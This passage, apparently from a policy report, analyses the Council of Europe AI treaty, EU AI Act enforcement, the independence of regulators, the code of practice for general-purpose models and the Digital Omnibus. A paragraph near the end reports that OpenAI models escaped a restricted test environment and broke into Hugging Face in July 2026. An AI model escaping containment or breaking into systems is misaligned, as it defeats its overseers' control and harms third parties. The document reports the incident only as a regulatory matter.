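| Require mechanisms for banning or limiting AI uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | States must assess the need for a ban or other measures |

In a statement quoted in CAIDP Europe's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, Caunes congratulated the Assembly for "listening to the voice of AI experts and civil society organisations" and called on the ministers to adopt its recommendations before they approved the treaty in May. This is her clearest recorded position on the text, although she didn't say which recommendations mattered most to her.

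The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 without any of the four changes. The treaty partly meets the Assembly's wish that security activities respect human rights law, but only because the draft already contained that condition. The lack of the change on elections probably matters little, since "democratic processes" surely includes them. The Assembly also suggested interpreting such terms in line with the standards of the European Court of Human Rights and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, which would make Article 5 less vague without an amendment. The change on security and defence would have mattered more, because it would have required governments to justify each restriction as necessary.

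### The case for the compromise

The Council of Europe defends the choice on private actors as necessary because legal systems differ. Some governments can promise to regulate companies when they sign a treaty, while others need the approval of a parliament that may not agree. The committee that preceded the negotiations had also recommended considering a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles. Stoyanova explains that the committee thought detailed duties might be premature, discourage states from joining and obstruct innovation.

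European negotiators had little to lose by accepting a flexible, less detailed text to attract more members, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Hoxtell cites the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime as a hopeful precedent, since it also set out general principles and gained influence well beyond Europe.

Stoyanova also defends the treaty's general wording, which might look like weaker protection than the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The Convention has no such list, and its general obligations apply to any AI system within its definition. Under the Act, a listed system can still avoid the high-risk duties. Software that helps officials examine asylum claims, for example, may avoid them if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", a phrase open to lengthy dispute.

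Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The preparatory study had called for the treaty to spell out what those obligations mean for AI, but Stoyanova concludes that it doesn't really do so. A judge could still use the treaty's principles, such as human dignity and transparency, to develop human rights law.

ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) is harsher and compares the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell". ECNL, which represented a conference of international NGOs in the talks, objects that the treaty has a security exemption, treats companies differently and turns rights into general principles. It also doubts that anyone can enforce such imprecise duties. Hoxtell calls the treaty as a whole an impressive achievement but agrees that its gaps lie where AI poses some of the greatest dangers to rights.

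Supporters and critics mostly agree about what the convention leaves out, but they disagree about whether a stricter treaty with fewer members would have been worth having. The answer depends partly on who joins.

### Signatures and ratifications

By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, so it was not yet in force.

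Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* notes that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so all three member ratifications are still missing. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, and none of them has signed separately. If they also leave ratification to the EU, the three member ratifications will have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

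The delay also postpones the treaty's expansion. Countries that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, and they need an invitation and the parties' unanimous consent, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024).

So far, the compromise has produced signatures from several important AI countries but no binding commitments outside the EU. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. If that is right, the United States obtained weaker provisions on companies but will not be bound by them for some time, if ever. The compromise could still lead to binding commitments from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which wanted the same flexibility and have signed.

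The declarations on private actors are more encouraging for Caunes and her allies. The Assembly had urged member states to apply the full treaty to companies. Of the three declarations on record, those of the EU and Norway do so, while Ukraine's does not. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, which commits it to less than it might seem. *Council of Europe AI Convention* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that two European Parliament committees had already found the treaty compatible with the Act when they recommended joining it. During the negotiations, civil society groups had told the EU, in a reply published by AlgorithmWatch, that the two frameworks should "complement rather than copy-paste each other". Other EU laws may also contribute,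 according to the declaration, but the treaty will probably add little to the AI Act for a job applicant ranked by a private employer's software.

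## Independent oversight, remedies and enforcement

The rejected job applicant therefore has to rely mostly on EU law. To hold anyone to account, she has to find out that software ranked her, have somewhere to complain or sue, and reach an authority that can act independently. In its papers, CAIDP Europe asks for more than the AI Act provides at each of these steps.

### Finding out

Organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about people, such as applicants or benefits claimants, must tell those people. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Companies must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. However, the public cannot see the entries for police, border and migration systems.

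CAIDP Europe also wants public authorities to keep AI registers that cover a system from procurement to termination. If a benefits agency registered a model at procurement, journalists and local politicians could object before the agency spent its money. A record of when the agency stopped using the model would help people who learn years later that the model had misjudged claims. But few claimants would consult a register, and those who did wouldn't learn from it that the model had flagged their files.

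In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed that companies that consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register it. They would still have to document their reasons, but Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* points out that nobody would see the document unless a regulator asked for it. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) adds that such secrecy makes a company's assessment harder to challenge. The final law keeps a registration requirement in changed form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* still concludes that the deal "weakens public transparency".

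### Complaining and suing

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints essential to enforcement and lists the authority's powers to inspect documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections, and impose penalties. But the Act only obliges the authority to take a complaint into account. Data protection law goes further by requiring a data protection authority to handle the complaint and report the outcome, and by letting the complainant go to court if it doesn't.

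The AI Act also gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to sue under data protection, discrimination or national liability law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that the German MEP Axel Voss has since accused the Commission of neglecting liability, and that other MEPs want to add liability provisions to the Act.

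CAIDP Europe asks for effective remedies through individual or collective action. The Representative Actions Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, so borrowers whom a bank's credit model scored incorrectly could seek compensation as a group. The directive suits job applicants and benefits claimants less well because they aren't consumers, but they could ask a non-profit to act for them under data protection law.

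The organisation also plans strategic litigation, which means choosing cases that could change the law or official practice for many other people. For example, a judgment against one benefits agency's model would put pressure on every agency with a similar one. In its first strategy paper, CAIDP Europe says it will test concrete cases so that rights do not "remain a dead letter".

*Climbing a wall*, a study of litigation against automated systems in migration and asylum, finds that barriers can stop civil society groups before they file anything. The groups have to gather evidence of actual or potential harm before they can choose between a data protection authority and a court. Registers of these systems would therefore help litigators a great deal, perhaps more than a new right to sue.

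### Organic and functional independence

A complaint about a government's software does little good if the authority handling it answers to that government. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". In *Strategic Priority 3*, CAIDP Europe asks for "both organic and functional independence" but defines neither. In public law, functional independence usually means nobody can instruct the authority on how to decide a case. Organic independence concerns the authority's structure, including who appoints and dismisses its head and who controls its staff and budget.

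In 2012, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Austria had not made its data protection commission independent enough. The commission's members had functional independence because they took no instructions from the government. But a federal official managed the commission's daily business, and its office staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery.

In June 2024, CAIDP Europe and 33 other organisations called for independent AI regulators in a joint letter to the Commission, the European consumer organisation BEUC's *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024). The signatories argued that governments are under pressure to attract AI companies and to use AI themselves, so a regulator under political control may fail to act on harm from AI. They accepted that a ministry might run market surveillance for other products, but wanted AI authorities to be free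 from government instruction.

In CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*, Caunes welcomed governments' efforts to set up AI oversight quickly but said that effective enforcement requires "the complete independence" of market surveillance authorities "in compliance with the EU AI Act".

This is a good policy argument, but the legal claim is weaker. The phrase "complete independence" comes from the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as quoted in FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), and Article 70 of the AI Act doesn't use it. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted independent regulators and governments pushed back, according to MLex's *Civil society organizations call for EU’s AI national regulators to be independent* (2024). *The AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks,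 says states can appoint "any kind of public entity".

Article 74(8), which gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) quotes, also counts against the claim. It requires states to choose a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to oversee high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections. Lawmakers would hardly have needed this rule if Article 70 already required complete independence in every area. The Court of Justice could still read "independently" strictly, because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights.

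### Should data protection authorities do the job?

CAIDP Europe's article, unlike the joint letter, also warns that giving the AI role to data protection authorities could have a "negative spill-over effect on their independence" and lead to uneven enforcement across Europe. The article doesn't explain how, but one possibility is that an authority would need new money and engineers from the government and would have to coordinate with bodies that ministers control. If the law allowed ministers to supervise the authority's AI work but not its data protection work, the same staff could handle one company's file under both sets of rules.

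The data protection authorities themselves want the role. *AI Act*, from the French authority CNIL, cites their experience with AI's effects on fundamental rights and says giving them the role would help the two laws work together. heise online's *AI Act* quotes Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, deputy chair of the European Data Protection Board, as calling the authorities "ideally suited to this role due to their complete independence".

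The argument for letting data protection authorities oversee AI in the public sector is probably the stronger one. In many countries the data protection authority may be the only suitable body that ministers cannot instruct, so excluding it could leave the job to a less independent one. CAIDP Europe's objection is strongest as an argument for a new authority with the same guarantees of independence and its own budget, which governments may not want to pay for.

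Legal guarantees also have limits. In a letter published by the European digital rights network EDRi (2025), civil society organisations objected to a new member of Ireland's Data Protection Commission who had held a senior public affairs post at one of the platforms it regulates. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) examines both outside influence and resources in its study of data protection authorities, since even an independent authority can do little with too few investigators.

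### The authorities that states have chosen

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's table of designations listed nine states that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test and certify AI systems. Twelve had made only partial designations, and six had named neither authority.

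Several of the nine fall short of what the joint letter asked for. Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which carries out government digital policy, and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency now have the leading role in their countries, although the letter had criticised both. Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies and made a minister the contact point until a new AI office could take over. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators, which EU telecoms law already partly protects from political instructions.

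Data protection authorities share AI supervision with other bodies in Denmark and Malta, and Luxembourg's draft law would make its data protection authority the main AI supervisor. The European Data Protection Supervisor likewise supervises AI in the EU's own institutions while remaining their data protection authority (EDPS, 2026). CAIDP Europe was right about uneven enforcement structures, but it is too early to say whether the new role weakens these authorities' independence, because the duties for high-risk systems haven't started.

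A formal designation may also not give people a working complaints route. The Danish law took effect in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor or complaints route for the rules that had just begun to apply. The law may not have covered those rules.

States have done better at naming the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. All 27 have done so, and these authorities can demand documents about high-risk systems. They can't fine a company under the AI Act, but they could give the job applicant a way to obtain evidence.

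### What the lobbying figures can prove

CAIDP Europe wants authorities to be independent of companies as well as governments, and it cites the 2023 meeting counts as evidence that industry has privileged access. Industry accounted for 81% of the meetings with members of the European Parliament and 87% of those with senior Commission officials. CAIDP Europe attributes the counts only to "studies and available data". They probably come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying and published similar counts in 2023 from the institutions' own meeting records.

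Those records were incomplete. For most of 2023, only MEPs with a formal role in a file, such as its lead negotiators, had to publish their meetings. The Commission's disclosure rules covered commissioners, their advisers and directors-general, but not the lower-ranking officials who do much of the drafting.

The counts are good evidence that industry got far more meetings, but they don't show that it influenced the law, because they don't record what anyone asked for or whether the text changed afterwards. They also don't show bias in granting meetings, since more companies than charities may have asked for one. "Industry" is broader than the "Big Tech" CAIDP Europe complains about. It includes small European firms, and manufacturers that buy AI and may want its developers to carry more of the duties. Demonstrating influence would require comparing the lobbyists' requests with successive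 drafts of the law.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

National authorities supervise AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In its 2024 analysis *EU AI Office*, CAIDP Europe called the new office a "slight adaptation" of an existing Commission directorate and regretted that the office's first webinar had hardly discussed fundamental rights. The office is still part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has examined whether an independent EU agency should take over enforcement of the EU's digital laws from the Commission.

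The code of practice tells model developers how they can comply with the Act. It is voluntary, and independent experts wrote it in a process run by the AI Office. CAIDP commented on the first draft, and CAIDP Europe's *CAIDP Comments on EU Code of Practice* lists the main recommendations. The final code of July 2025 adopted them only in part:

| CAIDP's request | The final code |
|---|---|
| Name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk | Not one of the four named risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |
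| Assess risks before release for all general-purpose models | Required only for the most capable models, those with systemic risk |
| Use accredited outside evaluators without conflicts of interest | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions and no accreditation scheme |
| Standardise incident reports | Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |

Critics saw the treatment of rights as a retreat. According to Tech Policy Press, the justification for weakening these protections during drafting was that other laws already provided them. That is partly true for discrimination by an employer, which is already illegal. It is less convincing for a flaw in a model that thousands of employers use, because each may be unaware of the flaw and the developer is best placed to fix it.

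None of CAIDP's listed recommendations mentions loss of human control over AI. The code's first draft already included it as a systemic risk, so CAIDP may have seen no need to ask. It is one of four risks named in the final code, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some of CAIDP's requests would still help with it, since an outside evaluator can test whether a model evades oversight as well as whether it discriminates.

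In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident exposed a gap that assessment before release doesn't close. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the rules applied. MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

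Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The public can send complaints to the AI Office, and people who work with model developers can report breaches confidentially. But the evaluation unit began with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

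### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus shows how much of this enforcement can survive political pressure to simplify EU law. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the law firm Morais Leitão reports. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives these dates:

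| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | New deadline for national "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
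| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

The law also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery, and lets the Commission limit the Act's application where rules for products such as medical devices already contain similar requirements. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, while national authorities still supervise systems in areas such as policing, border control, courts and finance. This should make enforcement more consistent, but it moves cases to an office inside the Commission.

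In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to give firms time to prepare and lawmakers time to simplify the rules further, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. The European AI Forum (2025) argued that overlapping EU laws hold back start-ups and small companies. France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, called the Commission's proposal "generally beneficial".

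In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups opposed any reopening of the law. Doctors, hospitals and product testing bodies joined consumer groups in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the testing bodies also have a commercial interest in strict rules. Amnesty International objected that high-risk systems released before the new deadline can escape many of the duties. After the deal, ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) said that lawmakers had rejected some of the most dangerous changes but still weakened protections.

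The industry's case for delay is strongest on technical requirements, because companies can't follow unfinished standards. It is much weaker on the duty to tell people about AI, which the Omnibus also delays, because an employer needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her. The delay also gives companies a reason to release products early. A company that puts hiring software on the market in November 2027 can avoid most of the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design.

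Caunes and Digihumanism don't appear to have taken a public position on the Omnibus. Neither Digihumanism nor CAIDP Europe signed the joint letter against it that civil society groups published in November 2025. CAIDP Europe's older papers suggest it would oppose the delay, at least for the duty to inform, because they treat knowing about the use of AI as a right in itself. They don't discuss the changes for machinery and medical devices.
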